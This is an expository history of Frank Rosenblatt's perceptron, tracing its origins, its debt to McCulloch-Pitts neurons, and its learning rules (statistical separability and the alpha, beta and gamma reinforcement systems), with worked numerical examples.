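# Rosenblatt's perceptron and the first models that learned weights from examples

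## Rosenblatt, Project PARA and the idea of a learned weight

The perceptron is a network of simple on-off units that the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt began designing in 1957 at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. It learned to sort patterns into classes, such as squares and circles, without a programmer writing a rule to tell them apart. An experimenter showed it examples, and after each one a fixed rule changed certain numbers inside the network. These numbers determined how it classified patterns. In *Frank Rosenblatt, my distinguished advisor*, a talk about his doctoral supervisor, Nagy (2011) credits Rosenblatt with inventing trainable artificial neural networks, which have since found many uses far from biology. Rosenblatt's own aim was a theory of how brains perceive and remember.

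### Weights, thresholds and labelled examples

To classify a pattern is to assign it to one of several classes, such as squares or circles. This is hard because members of the same class vary. Rosenblatt (1958) noted in *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton* that a machine could compare a square with a library of stored images if the square always appeared in the same place, at the same angle and in the same size. But squares can appear anywhere on the retina, and a man or an ocean wave has no rigid shape to store. A system therefore has to recognize new members of a class after seeing only a limited sample, which Rosenblatt called the problem of perceptual generalization.

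A threshold unit is about the simplest device that can classify anything. It works like a person who decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella by looking for three signs: dark cloud, a falling barometer and wind. Each sign has a number for how much it counts, say 1 for cloud, 2 for the barometer and 1 for wind. The person adds up the numbers of the signs that are present and takes the umbrella if the sum is at least 3. Cloud and wind add up to 2, so the person leaves the umbrella at home, but cloud and a falling barometer add up to 3, so the person takes it. The numbers 1, 2 and 1 are the weights, and 3 is the threshold.

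In this version, a person who knows something about weather chose all four numbers. Another way is to start every weight at 0 and adjust the weights using a record of past mornings. Each entry in the record is a labelled example, meaning a pattern (the signs that were present) together with the right answer (rain or no rain). A rule changes the weights after each entry. One possible rule adds 1 to the weight of every sign present if the morning turned wet, and subtracts 1 from each of those weights if it stayed dry. Four mornings are enough to show how this works.

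| Morning | Signs present | Outcome | Weight of cloud | Weight of barometer | Weight of wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | cloud, barometer | rain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | cloud, wind | dry | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | barometer, wind | rain | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | all three | rain | 1 | 3 | 1 |

With the threshold still at 3, the learned weights of 1, 3 and 1 give the right answer for all four mornings. They do not always agree with the hand-set weights. If the barometer falls and there is neither cloud nor wind, the hand-set weights give 2 and the learned weights give 3, so only the learned weights call for an umbrella. The record has no such morning, so the four examples cannot settle which answer is right. Whoever wrote the learning rule needed no opinion about barometers, because the rule uses only the signs that were present and the answer. It would run unchanged on different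 material.

It can also go wrong. Ten more dry mornings with cloud and wind would lower the weights of cloud and wind to −9 each, and the unit would then miss the rain of the first morning, only because dry mornings had become so common in the record. Rosenblatt ran into this trouble with some of his own early rules. In *The Perceptron* (1958), the paper that introduced the design to psychologists, he complained of systems that came to prefer a wrong response because the examples tied to it were larger or more frequent. Much therefore depends on the exact rule for changing the weights, and he tried several.

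Even in the learned version of the umbrella example, a person had to decide that cloud, barometer and wind were the signs worth watching. Rosenblatt tried to remove most of that choice too. The signs in a perceptron are the states of a large set of intermediate units, each of which responds to a scattering of points in the image, and Rosenblatt used a table of random numbers to choose the points. The perceptron had to learn only the weights that set how much each unit counts towards an answer.

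Rosenblatt called such a number a "value", which he wrote as V. In his 1958 paper he left open whether V would physically be the amplitude, frequency or delay of a unit's impulses, or the chance that they get through at all. The value belonged to the sending unit and applied to all its outgoing signals, whereas a weight in today's sense belongs to a single connection. The two are equivalent if a unit sends its signal to only one destination. By 1961 Rosenblatt had moved closer to the modern arrangement. The definition from Rosenblatt's book that Nagy reproduces gives the perceptron a "variable interaction matrix V", in effect a table of numbers for pairs of units. Hay, Lynch and Smith (1960) explain in *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* that every unit switches on only when the sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and that the changeable values "form the memory of the perceptron".

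Hay and colleagues also distinguished between training with labels and training without them. An operator could teach the machine a particular classification by example, either forcing the right response each time or correcting the machine after its mistakes. Without labels, the machine would still divide the patterns into classes, on some basis that it formed itself. In 1958 this second ability excited Rosenblatt at least as much as the first. Most accounts of the perceptron describe weights learned with a teacher who supplies the answers, which is only part of what he hoped for.

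### A psychologist's question

Rosenblatt was born in New Rochelle, New York, in 1928. He studied at Cornell University, graduating in social psychology in 1950 and completing a doctorate in psychology in 1956. The biographical note printed with his magazine article traces his interest in measurement to research on schizophrenia in the early 1950s, when he held a US Public Health Service fellowship. His thesis applied a new technique of data analysis to the measurement of personality. He built a special digital computer, the EPAC, for the calculations, and got most of his training in electronics that way. By then he had concluded that psychology would not have a sound theory until someone understood the biophysics of memory and cognition. In about 1955 he joined the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory as a research psychologist, where his duties included work on weapon control systems.

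Rosenblatt opened his November 1958 paper by asking how organisms sense information, in what form they store it, and how stored information influences recognition and behaviour. He left the first question to physiologists and took up the other two. On storage, he opposed the view that the brain keeps coded images of what it has seen, which someone who knew the code could in principle read back like a photographic negative. He sided with what he called the "connectionist" position. On this view, the brain may never record the image at all, and instead retains a preference for a certain response as new or stronger pathways between cells.

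The umbrella weights behave this way. Nobody could recover the four mornings from the numbers 1, 3 and 1, because many other records would have produced them, yet they give the right answer when one of those mornings comes round again. Rosenblatt (1961) recalled in *Principles of Neurodynamics* that when he proposed the first perceptron he was chiefly concerned with memory storage, particularly the findings of the psychologist Karl Lashley and others that a memory seems to have no single location in the brain and that one region of the cortex can often stand in for another. He wanted this property because a memory spread over many values would account for those findings. In the 1958 paper, he argued that removing some of the units would make all the associations somewhat worse without eliminating any single one. He soon decided that he could not explain how a brain remembers without asking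 what it remembers, so he extended the model of memory to cover perception as well.

Rosenblatt's claim about V in the brain deserves some caution. He admitted that V was the one assumption in the theory with no clearly identified counterpart in nerve tissue, and he attributed this to the difficulty of measuring it. He argued that in the more advanced models the values settle near an equilibrium and fluctuate only slightly, so physiologists could easily have missed them. That may be so, but it also made the theory's central assumption hard to test.

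The second is his starting assumption that a perceiving system has to learn similarity. Before learning, he wrote, two squares would look no more alike to it than a square and a circle. His own explanation of why the perceptron generalizes is hard to reconcile with this. Even before training, a new square tends to share more active intermediate units with other squares than with circles, because of the fixed wiring. Training on examples then links those units to an answer.

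The word "perceptron" quickly came to suggest a gadget for reading shapes, which annoyed Rosenblatt. In the preface to the 1961 book, he insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition". Nagy makes a related complaint about the common remark that the later machine could recognize letters of the alphabet. Commercial equipment for reading printed characters had already been on sale for several years. The perceptron was interesting because it had learned its letters by being corrected when it got one wrong.

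### What dates from 1957

Rosenblatt meant "perceptron" as a generic name for a variety of theoretical nerve nets, though writers often refer to "the perceptron of 1957" as if it were one device. He disliked the capital P that popularizers gave the word. When people asked how Perceptron was performing today, he was tempted to answer, "Very well, thank you, and how are Neutron and Electron behaving?" The date is also misleading, because several things that people date to 1957 came one to five years later.

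The work began as Project PARA (Perceiving and Recognizing Automaton), an internal research programme at the laboratory. According to Rosenblatt, it had been running for over a year when the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, began to support it in July 1957. It would therefore have started by mid-1956, close to the time of his doctorate.

In January 1957, before the Navy money, Rosenblatt wrote laboratory report 85-460-1, *The Perceptron, A Perceiving and Recognizing Automaton*. The perceptron is usually dated to 1957 because of this report, and in 1961 Rosenblatt cited it as his first description of the perceptron. Neither the magazine article nor the *Psychological Review* paper, both from 1958, cites it. A footnote in the latter instead calls a January 1958 report, *The Perceptron: A Theory of Statistical Separability in Cognitive Systems*, the "first full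 report on the program". Rosenblatt referred readers to that report for derivations that the paper left out. SNAC's catalogue record for *Frank Rosenblatt publications, 1956-1958*, a small collection at Cornell's library, also omits the 1957 report. It lists four items from the laboratory, all dated 1958. In the 1961 preface Rosenblatt conceded that the "preliminary reports" had lacked mathematical rigour. He did not say which reports he meant, though the one of January 1957 seems a likely candidate.

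It seems fair, then, to date the name and the basic proposal to January 1957, but the date of the mathematics is less certain. Rosenblatt wrote that the main theoretical results, including the prediction that a perceptron could learn to tell squares from circles, were in place by the autumn of 1957, but he cited the January 1958 report for them. He also wrote that simulations began in the autumn of 1957 on an IBM 704, a large general-purpose computer that worked through the units of a simulated perceptron one at a time. Many of these experiments were complete by the summer of 1958.

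No perceptron existed as a machine in 1957, and in the summer of 1958 Rosenblatt still expected to finish a working model "within the next year". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* applies a *New York Times* headline of 13 July 1958, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", to the Mark I, but Rosenblatt was still planning that machine at the time.

The documents most readers know came later still. *Psychological Review* received his paper in April 1958 and printed it that November. The operators' manual for the Mark I is dated 15 February 1960, and in the same month the laboratory issued his report on whether the training procedures converge, that is, reach a correct set of values and stop changing. *Principles of Neurodynamics* appeared first as a laboratory report on 15 March 1961 and then as a book from Spartan Books in 1962. It contains the fullest form of the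 theory, including much that Rosenblatt had not worked out in 1957.

The Navy paid for most of this work. In the preface to his book, Rosenblatt (1962) wrote that its support began in July 1957 for the group in Buffalo and in September 1959 for a second group at Cornell University in Ithaca. He also thanked the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center for help with the Mark I, and the Atomic Energy Commission for the use of a computing centre at New York University. According to Nagy, most of the Navy's money went into building machines, but most of the significant results came from simulations on ordinary computers.

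Rosenblatt worked in the Ithaca group, the Cognitive Systems Research Program, for the rest of his life. It started in the university's computing centre and from 1965 was part of the Section of Neurobiology and Behavior. Cornell University's *Final Summary Report on Contract Nonr 401-40*, which Rosenblatt wrote in March 1971, lists twelve doctoral theses completed there. Some of the work continued the perceptron directly, including a large machine called Tobermory that learned to tell spoken syllables apart. Other projects returned to his original question through surgical studies of memory in cats and experiments on whether extracts from the brains of trained rats affect behaviour. He died in a boating accident in July 1971, on his forty-third birthday.

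## From the McCulloch-Pitts neuron to the perceptron's three kinds of unit

The threshold unit dates from 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts treated the nerve cell as a switch so that they could describe networks of cells in the notation of logic. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt called his own unit "a direct descendant" of theirs. But he was impatient with the brain models other theorists had built from such units, and he designed much of the perceptron in reaction to them.

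### The neuron as a logical switch

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, made five assumptions. A neuron either fires or stays silent. It fires when a fixed number of its excitatory inputs are active at nearly the same moment, and this number, the threshold, does not depend on what the neuron did before. The only significant delay is at the synapse, the junction where one cell acts on the next, so a theorist can treat time as a series of equal steps. One active inhibitory input stops the neuron from firing, however many excitatory inputs are active. Finally, the structure of the net never changes.

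Wang and Raj (2017), in *On the Origin of Deep Learning*, put this neuron into one line of modern notation. Its output is 1 if

Σ wᵢxᵢ ≥ θ and every zⱼ = 0,

and otherwise it is 0. Each x is an excitatory input (1 or 0), each w is its weight, θ is the threshold and each z is an inhibitory input. McCulloch and Pitts did not write of weights, but they let a sending neuron make several contacts with the same receiving neuron, and the number of contacts did the same job. The hand-set umbrella rule is a neuron of this kind. The barometer makes two contacts, cloud and wind make one each, and the threshold is 3.

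The logical operation a McCulloch-Pitts neuron computes depends on its threshold and on whether each input is excitatory or inhibitory. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, A and B, with one contact each. If both are excitatory, the neuron computes OR at a threshold of 1, since either input can fire it, and AND at a threshold of 2, since it needs both. If B is inhibitory and the threshold is 1, the neuron fires only when A is active and B is not.

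| A | B | OR (threshold 1) | AND (threshold 2) | A but not B (threshold 1, B inhibitory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These, together with a neuron that repeats its input one step later, are the only elements needed to build nets without loops. McCulloch and Pitts used them to model an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it stays there. In their net, a delay neuron repeats the cold receptor's signal one step later. An AND of the delay neuron and the cold receptor signals "cold", so it fires only if the touch lasts two steps. Another neuron fires if the delay neuron is on and the cold receptor is off, which means the cold has just stopped. An OR of this neuron and the heat receptor signals "heat".

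The net reproduces the illusion, but it also signals heat just after a long touch ends, although McCulloch and Pitts say a long touch should feel only cold. To remove the fault, a designer would have to specify more neurons, because everything such a net does comes from its designer.

### Changeable connections and loops

McCulloch and Pitts assumed that the net never changes, but they accepted that learning appears to need permanent alterations in it. The simplest alteration they considered was a contact that has no effect until it happens to be active when the receiving neuron fires, after which it permanently becomes an ordinary contact. For example, if a bell rings while a dog is already salivating at the sight of food, the bell's contact would start to work, and later the bell alone would make the dog salivate.

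McCulloch and Pitts's seventh theorem reads "Alterable synapses can be replaced by circles." A circle is a closed chain of neurons round which activity can keep running. The replacement net has to fire if food was present a step ago, or if the bell rang a step ago and bell and food had coincided at some earlier time. A circle can store whether they have coincided. It can be a single neuron with a threshold of 2, one contact from the bell, one from the food and two from its own output. This neuron stays silent until bell and food coincide, after which its own two contacts keep it firing. A second neuron that fires only when it receives signals from both the first neuron and the bell can then drive the salivation. The net behaves as though a connection had changed, although its connections are fixed.

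McCulloch and Pitts wrote that neither of them considered the equivalence "a factual explanation". They believed that real learning was a lasting change that could survive sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma. A signal running round a loop disappears if the whole net falls silent, and Rosenblatt pointed out that their postulates therefore leave no room for a memory that outlasts a period of total inactivity. He granted that a net could imitate the behaviour of a system with any sort of memory, provided that activity continued somewhere in the net.

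McCulloch and Pitts used the theorem to show that learning would not create behaviour their logical calculus could not describe. Their alterable contact is crude as a learning rule, because a single coincidence takes it from no effect to full effect and nothing reverses the change. A net that had picked up a false association could not correct it. The umbrella example needed weights that could move up and down by degrees.

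### What Rosenblatt kept and what he changed

Rosenblatt kept the all-or-nothing unit with a fixed threshold and changed most of what surrounded it.

| | McCulloch and Pitts, 1943 | Rosenblatt, 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a unit | on or off | on or off |
| When a unit fires | enough excitatory inputs are active, and no inhibitory one | excitatory inputs minus inhibitory inputs reach the threshold |
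| Wiring | the designer specifies every connection | random, within a few statistical limits |
| What learning alters | nothing in the net itself | the output value, V, of each association unit |
| Mathematics | symbolic logic | probability theory |

Rosenblatt's change from vetoing to subtracting inhibition gave his nets no new logical powers, though it mattered a good deal for his statistics. McCulloch and Pitts had already considered a subtracting version, in which each active inhibitory contact raises the threshold by one. They proved that for every net with one kind of inhibition there is a net with the other kind that behaves in the same way, though perhaps with a different delay. A designer can turn a subtracting input into a veto by giving it enough contacts.

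Random wiring was a much bigger departure. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt divided brain modellers into two camps. Those who followed the "monotypic" approach chose a psychological function, such as recognizing a shape of any size, designed a particular net to compute it, and then looked for resemblances between the net and a brain. Those who followed the "genotypic" approach, as he did, started with rules for generating a class of nets and asked what typical members could do. A rule might fix the number of connections for each unit and leave the rest to chance.

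Rosenblatt objected to the monotypic approach for several reasons. It had to start from a full account of an organism's behaviour, which nobody had for any species. The nets it produced often used more neurons than a nervous system contains. James Culbertson, one of the theorists he criticised, had published a 1956 paper titled "Some Uneconomical Robots". Some nets would also stop working if a single connection was wrong. Once a theorist had designed a net to perform a function, studying it further could reveal little beyond what the theorist had built into it. Nobody could check the net against a brain either, because no technique could trace individual connections in nerve tissue finely enough.

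Rosenblatt also argued that a working design established very little, since an enormous number of different nets would do the same job equally well. Such a design showed only that some net could perform the function, which McCulloch and Pitts had already proved in 1943 for any function that could be defined exactly. They had themselves written that an observer cannot infer a unique net from behaviour alone.

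By 1958 Rosenblatt had concluded that no refinement of the logical models would account for biological intelligence. He wanted a "difference in principle", and he thought symbolic logic was the wrong language for describing a system when a theorist knows only its gross organization. I think a better design might answer the argument from anatomy, but the argument about language is harder to answer.

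If chance plays a large part in how a brain grows its connections, a theory has to describe what nets of a certain kind usually do.

The psychologist Stuart Sutherland criticised the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb on this point, in a passage that Rosenblatt quoted at length. Sutherland argued that if every individual produces the same behaviour through different circuits, nobody can ever predict behaviour in detail from a detailed model of the circuits. Rosenblatt answered that random parts often produce regular behaviour in physics, as in statistical mechanics. He conceded that some nerve connections form with great precision, and concluded that the brain must mix specific and random wiring in proportions that nobody yet knew.

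Rosenblatt also tried to keep his own theory open to refutation. In the 1958 paper he complained that psychologists could rescue any theory of learning by adjusting its constants, and repeated a remark attributed to the chemist George Kistiakowsky: "given seven parameters, I could fit an elephant." His own theory had six: the numbers of excitatory and inhibitory connections to each association unit, its threshold, the proportion of response units it connects to, and the total numbers of association units and response units. He argued that these were different because an investigator could measure each one without looking at the behaviour it was supposed to predict. That is true of a simulated perceptron, whose experimenter sets all six, but for a brain somebody would first have to measure them.

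### Debts to Hebb and Hayek

Rosenblatt drew the perceptron's psychological assumptions largely from Hebb's *The Organization of Behavior* (1949) and *The Sensory Order* (1952) by the economist Friedrich Hayek, and also from the work of W. Ross Ashby and Albert Uttley. He assumed that the most important networks are largely random at birth, and that activity then changes the cells, so that a stimulus becomes more or less likely to set off a given response. In his account, similar stimuli come to form pathways to the same responding cells, and dissimilar stimuli to different ones. Reward and punishment can help or hinder this process. Stimuli count as similar if they activate the same cells, so similarity depends on how the perceiving system is organized as well as on the shapes in the world.

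Hebb proposed that activity strengthens the connections between cells. Wang and Raj credit him with the slogan "Cells that fire together, wire together". In the more exact passage they quote from his book, the connection from cell A to cell B grows stronger when A "repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing it". They translate this as Δw = ηxy, where the change in a weight (Δw) is a small constant (η) times the activities of the sending cell (x) and the receiving cell (y). Hebb also suggested that cells which are often active together form "cell assemblies", and that activity in an assembly corresponds to an elementary idea.

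Rosenblatt took from Hayek the view that recognizing the attributes of a stimulus is essentially a problem of classification, which is the task a perceptron performs. He noted that Hayek's book had also inspired Uttley to design automata that classify.

Rosenblatt acknowledged his debt to both but also criticised them. In 1958 he described their theories as suggestions of what to look for, too inexact for anyone to tell whether the systems they described would work. Hebb had never produced a model from which a psychologist could predict behaviour. A group at IBM under Nathaniel Rochester did simulate cell assemblies on a computer, but they had to make up many of the details, so Rosenblatt thought their inconclusive results were weak evidence about Hebb's theory. He claimed that the perceptron was the first completed bridge between the physiology of nerve cells and psychologists' learning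 curves. This was a large claim for a theory with such simple wiring, cells and stimuli, though he left open how well the bridge would hold up in use.

### From the retina to a response

A simple perceptron has three kinds of unit. The sensory units, or S-units, are the points of an artificial retina, and each is on or off depending on the light that falls on it. Each association unit, or A-unit, receives connections from S-units scattered at random over the retina. Some of these connections excite and others inhibit, and the A-unit fires if the excitation minus the inhibition reaches its threshold. The response units, or R-units, receive signals from the A-units, and an active R-unit stands for an answer such as "square". The A-units that send signals to a given R-unit are its source-set.

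Rosenblatt (1958) modelled this arrangement on a rough picture of the brain. Nerve fibres from the eye first reach a projection area, which preserves a map of the visual field. Beyond it the connections become more and more tangled, but an orderly signal still emerges at the motor cortex. His fuller design also had a projection area. Each unit there connects to a cluster of nearby points, which makes it good at detecting edges. The simple version omits the projection area and connects the retina directly to the A-units.

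A retina of nine S-units is enough to show how a pattern passes through a perceptron. The units are in three rows, numbered 1 to 3 along the top, 4 to 6 in the middle and 7 to 9 along the bottom. A "top-heavy" pattern lights the whole top row and two of the middle points, and a "bottom-heavy" pattern lights the whole bottom row and two of the middle points, so each class has three members. Every A-unit has two excitatory connections and a threshold of 2, which makes it one of the AND neurons of 1943. A real perceptron would draw the pairs of points at random, but for simplicity each source-set here contains one A-unit for every possible pair, giving 36 A-units for the "top" response and another 36 for the "bottom" response.

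The experimenter now lights points 1 to 5. These five points contain ten pairs, so ten A-units fire in each source-set. All values are equal at the start, so the two R-units receive equal signals and the pattern does not yet favor either response. The experimenter forces the "top" response, and the value of each of the ten active A-units in its source-set rises by 1. Then the experimenter lights points 5 to 9 and forces the "bottom" response, and ten A-units in the other source-set gain 1 each.

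The test pattern is top-heavy, with points 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 lit, and was not used in training. It shares four points with the first training pattern. These form six pairs, so six of the active A-units in the "top" source-set carry the extra value. The test pattern shares only points 5 and 6 with the second training pattern, so only one active A-unit in the "bottom" source-set carries the extra value. The "top" response wins by 6 to 1.

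In the ordinary perceptron, the connections from the S-units in the retina to the A-units are set at random and do not change. A given pattern therefore activates the same A-units before and after training, and learning alters only how strongly each A-unit influences the response. Rosenblatt's 1962 book has a chapter on perceptrons in which the connections from S-units to A-units change as well.

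The R-units also compete. Rosenblatt distinguished a brief first phase, in which A-units throughout the system respond, from a second phase, in which one R-unit has become dominant. In the version he analysed most, the dominant R-unit inhibits every A-unit outside its own source-set. This suppresses the other R-units and limits changes in value to the A-units in the dominant unit's source-set. An A-unit that belongs to two source-sets adds the same amount to both, because its value belongs to the unit and not to a particular connection, so it cannot help decide between them.

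### Statistical separability

The small perceptron gave the right answer because top-heavy patterns share more A-units with each other than with bottom-heavy ones. Rosenblatt's theory of statistical separability explains in general when this happens in a randomly wired net, using two probabilities. Pa is the expected proportion of A-units that a stimulus of a given size activates. Pc is the probability that an A-unit that responds to one given stimulus also responds to another.

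In the example, each pattern activates 10 of the 36 A-units in a source-set, so Pa is 10/36, or about 0.28. Any two different top-heavy patterns share six of their ten active A-units, so Pc within the class is 0.6. A top-heavy and a bottom-heavy pattern share at most one, so Pc between the classes is at most 0.1.

For a large retina, Rosenblatt could calculate both numbers from the wiring. Let each A-unit have x excitatory and y inhibitory connections and a threshold of θ, and let the stimulus light a proportion R of the retina. The number of lit excitatory points, e, then behaves like the number of heads in x tosses of a coin that comes up heads with probability R. The number of lit inhibitory points, i, behaves in the same way over y tosses. The unit fires if e − i is at least θ, so

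Pa = Σ C(x,e) Rᵉ(1−R)ˣ⁻ᵉ · C(y,i) Rⁱ(1−R)ʸ⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs over every e and i with e − i ≥ θ, and C(x,e) is the number of ways to choose e points from x. With two excitatory connections, none inhibitory and a threshold of 2, this reduces to R². A stimulus that lights five ninths of a large retina would give 0.31, close to the 0.28 of the nine-point example.

The formula also shows that subtracting inhibition can make Pa depend less on the size of the stimulus. Suppose each A-unit has two excitatory connections and a threshold of 1. As the stimulus grows from a fifth of the retina to half of it, Pa rises from 0.36 to 0.75, so a large pattern would activate far more units than a small one, whatever its shape. If each unit also has two inhibitory connections, Pa rises only from 0.24 to 0.31. Rosenblatt thought this smaller rise very important for any system that needs Pa to stay near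 its best level.

The threshold controls how finely the A-units distinguish patterns. If a unit has ten excitatory connections and needs all ten to fire, Pc is the tenth power of the proportion of the first pattern's points that the second also lights. Pc is then 0.35 for an overlap of 90%, 0.11 for 80%, and about 0.001 for 50%. Such units respond alike only to nearly identical patterns, which helps the perceptron tell patterns apart but gives it less to generalize from. With a low threshold, Pc stays above zero even for two patterns with no points in common, because different points can fire the same unit.

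Rosenblatt's condition for learning a class and generalizing to its new members was

Pc within the class > Pa > Pc between the classes.

Pa is the middle term because it is the value Pc would have by chance, if a unit's response to one pattern gave no information about its response to another. The condition therefore requires patterns of the same class to share more A-units than chance would give, and patterns of different classes to share fewer. The example meets it, since Pc is 0.6 within a class, Pa is 0.28, and Pc is at most 0.1 between classes.

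A larger Pc within a class than between classes is enough when both classes supply equally many examples, but may not be enough when the numbers differ. If the experimenter shows the bottom-heavy training pattern ten times and the top-heavy one only once, the new top-heavy pattern collects 10 points of value for "bottom" and only 6 for "top", so the perceptron misclassifies it. One of Rosenblatt's remedies was to let the active A-units gain at the expense of the inactive ones in the same source-set, so that the total never changes. On average, a unit then gains only from patterns that share A-units at a rate above Pa, and loses from the rest. Under this rule the same training gives "top" a score of about +4.5 and "bottom" about −25, and more examples of the wrong class push its score further down.

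Whether real patterns meet the condition depends on the patterns as much as on the perceptron. Rosenblatt considered an experiment with 1,000 random scatterings of dots, in which the experimenter arbitrarily assigns the first 500 to one response and the rest to another. The perceptron can learn these assignments better than chance, though its success falls back towards chance as the number of patterns grows. It can never do better than chance on a scattering it has not seen, because the scatterings in each group have no more in common with one another than with those in the other group. Rosenblatt wrote that a suitable choice of connections and thresholds would satisfy the condition for most simple geometrical shapes, and he referred readers to his January 1958 report for the proof.

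Rosenblatt acknowledged that the simple perceptron judges similarity by how much patterns overlap on the retina, not by their outlines. A square on the left of the retina and an identical square on the right may share no S-units. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt reserved "pure generalization" for carrying a response across such a gap, and stated that the simplest perceptrons cannot do it. He moved what he had called generalization in 1958 to his discussion of discrimination, describing it as "a rough approximation to identity". The nine-point perceptron has the same weakness. If the top row of a pattern is moved to the bottom, the perceptron outputs "bottom", even though the row's shape has not changed.

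## The reinforcement rules of 1957 and 1958

A perceptron's wiring determines which A-units a pattern activates, and a reinforcement rule determines how the values of those units then change. Rosenblatt used "reinforcement" for any such change, whether or not it helped. Under most of the rules he described in 1958, a unit gained value simply by being active while its response was on. The rule that textbooks teach today, which changes the weights only after a wrong answer, came later.

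### One value for each unit

In the 1958 paper, Rosenblatt treated value as a fairly stable property of the cell, probably dependent on its metabolism. He assumed that activity tends to raise a cell's value, and in some models the value decays while the cell is inactive. He was most interested in models in which cells compete for metabolic materials, so that the more active cells gain at the expense of the others.

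Each value belongs to a whole unit, so it amounts to one weight per connection only if source-sets do not overlap, as in the examples below. Rosenblatt excluded shared units when he counted the "effective" units in a source-set. By 1961 he had restated the rules to apply to connections instead of units, so training could raise a unit's influence on one response and lower its influence on another.

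### Alpha, beta and gamma

The 1958 paper compares three rules, which Rosenblatt called the alpha, beta and gamma systems. Suppose the "square" response is dominant, its source-set has ten A-units, and the current pattern activates four of them.

Under the alpha rule, a unit gains 1 for every unit of time it is active and keeps the gain indefinitely. The four active units gain 1 each, so the total for the source-set rises by 4, and nothing else changes.

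Under the beta rule, every source-set gains the same fixed amount, K, in each unit of time. In the dominant source-set, the active units share K, so if K is 4, the four active units again gain 1 each. If only two units were active, they would gain 2 each. The other source-sets also gain K, although the dominant response has silenced them, and each spreads it evenly over its units.

The gamma rule, the remedy already applied to the nine-point perceptron, keeps the total of a source-set constant. The four active units gain 1 each, so the six inactive units in the same source-set lose 4 in total, or 2/3 each.

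| Change in value | Alpha | Beta (K = 4) | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 4 active units | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Each of the 6 inactive units in the same source-set | 0 | 0 | −2/3 |
| Each of the 10 units in another source-set | 0 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Total, dominant source-set | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Total, other source-set | 0 | +4 | 0 |

In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt defined gamma a little differently. Each active unit first gains 1, and the rule then subtracts the total gain in equal shares from all ten units, including the active ones. Each active unit therefore changes by +0.6 and each inactive one by −0.4. These are the 1958 changes multiplied by 0.6, and they also add up to zero.

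In his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) described another arrangement, in which the active units of both source-sets gain value. Feedback from the winning response might double the activity of the units in its source-set, so they gain value twice as fast as the active units in the other set. Since the response depends on which source-set sends the stronger signal, only the difference between the two gains matters, and on average the effect is like that of the alpha rule.

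### How a constant total prevents bias

The nine-point perceptron misclassified a pattern because the experimenter had trained one response more often than the other. Under the alpha rule, this imbalance biases the response even to patterns that resemble neither class. Suppose the experimenter reinforces "square" nine times and "circle" once, and each pattern activates four of the ten units in the source-set. The "square" units then have a total value of 36, an average of 3.6 each, and the "circle" units have a total of 4, an average of 0.4 each. A new pattern that resembles neither class and activates four random units in each source-set will on average send 14.4 to "square" and 1.6 to "circle", so the perceptron will answer "square" to almost anything. Large patterns cause the same bias because they activate more units and so add more value at each showing.

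Under the gamma rule both totals stay at zero, however often the experimenter reinforces either response. The values of four units chosen at random from either source-set therefore have an expected sum of zero. A pattern unrelated to the training is not biased towards the more frequent response, because such a bias requires the pattern to share more units with the training patterns than chance would provide.

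Rosenblatt's 1961 notation makes this exact. Let nᵢ and nⱼ be the numbers of A-units that patterns i and j activate, nᵢⱼ the number they both activate, and N the number of units in the source-set. Reinforcing pattern i once then changes the signal that pattern j sends by

nᵢⱼ under the alpha rule, and nᵢⱼ − nᵢnⱼ/N under the gamma rule.

The term nᵢnⱼ/N is the overlap expected by chance. In a source-set of ten, two patterns that each activate four units would share 1.6 units on average. If they share three, reinforcing one adds 1.4 to the other's signal. If they share only one, reinforcement subtracts 0.6. The alpha rule would add 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, and it never subtracts.

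Unequal training still has some effect under the gamma rule. Values in a heavily trained source-set spread further above and below zero, so chance overlaps produce larger accidental signals. Even so, Rosenblatt calculated that a gamma system whose responses receive varying numbers of examples performs as well as the better version of the alpha system does with equal numbers. That version compares the average value of the active units in each source-set instead of their sum, which makes it less sensitive to how many units are active. For gamma systems, using averages or sums makes no difference.

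Beta also keeps the average values of the source-sets equal, but it did worse than alpha in Rosenblatt's comparison because its values never stop growing. After 100 units of time with K at 4, each source-set of ten would hold a total of 400, or 40 per unit. If a pattern happened to activate five units in one source-set and four in another, the first set's sum would start about 40 higher, while a single reinforcement adds only 1 to a unit. Rosenblatt did not include beta among the standard rules he defined in 1961.

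The gamma rule has no advantage if the classes are already balanced. Rosenblatt calculated the performance of the alpha and gamma rules on horizontal and vertical bars of equal size, with the same number of bars in each class and each bar shown equally often, and the two curves coincided.

The gamma rule is also harder to build, because the change in each unit depends on the activity of all the others in its source-set. In the Mark I, each R-unit had a "zeroing unit" that added or subtracted equal amounts across the source-set whenever the total drifted from zero. Hay and colleagues explain that the reinforcing voltage was twice the zeroing voltage, so the zeroing unit could fail to keep up if a pattern activated more than half the source-set. They recommended gamma for most forced learning and warned that alpha required equal representation of the classes.

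### Bivalent systems, reward and punishment

In all three systems an active unit can only gain value. Reinforcing a wrong answer makes it more likely to recur, so an experimenter can only withhold reinforcement or force the right answer. In what Rosenblatt called a bivalent system, an active unit can also lose value. He considered several versions, and the most efficient worked as follows.

| | Source-set of a response that is on | Source-set of a response that is off |
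|---|---|---|
| Positive reinforcement | active units gain | active units lose |
| Negative reinforcement | active units lose | active units gain |

Positive reinforcement strengthens the response the perceptron has just given, and negative reinforcement weakens it. If an experimenter applies positive reinforcement after right answers and negative reinforcement after wrong ones, they work as reward and punishment.

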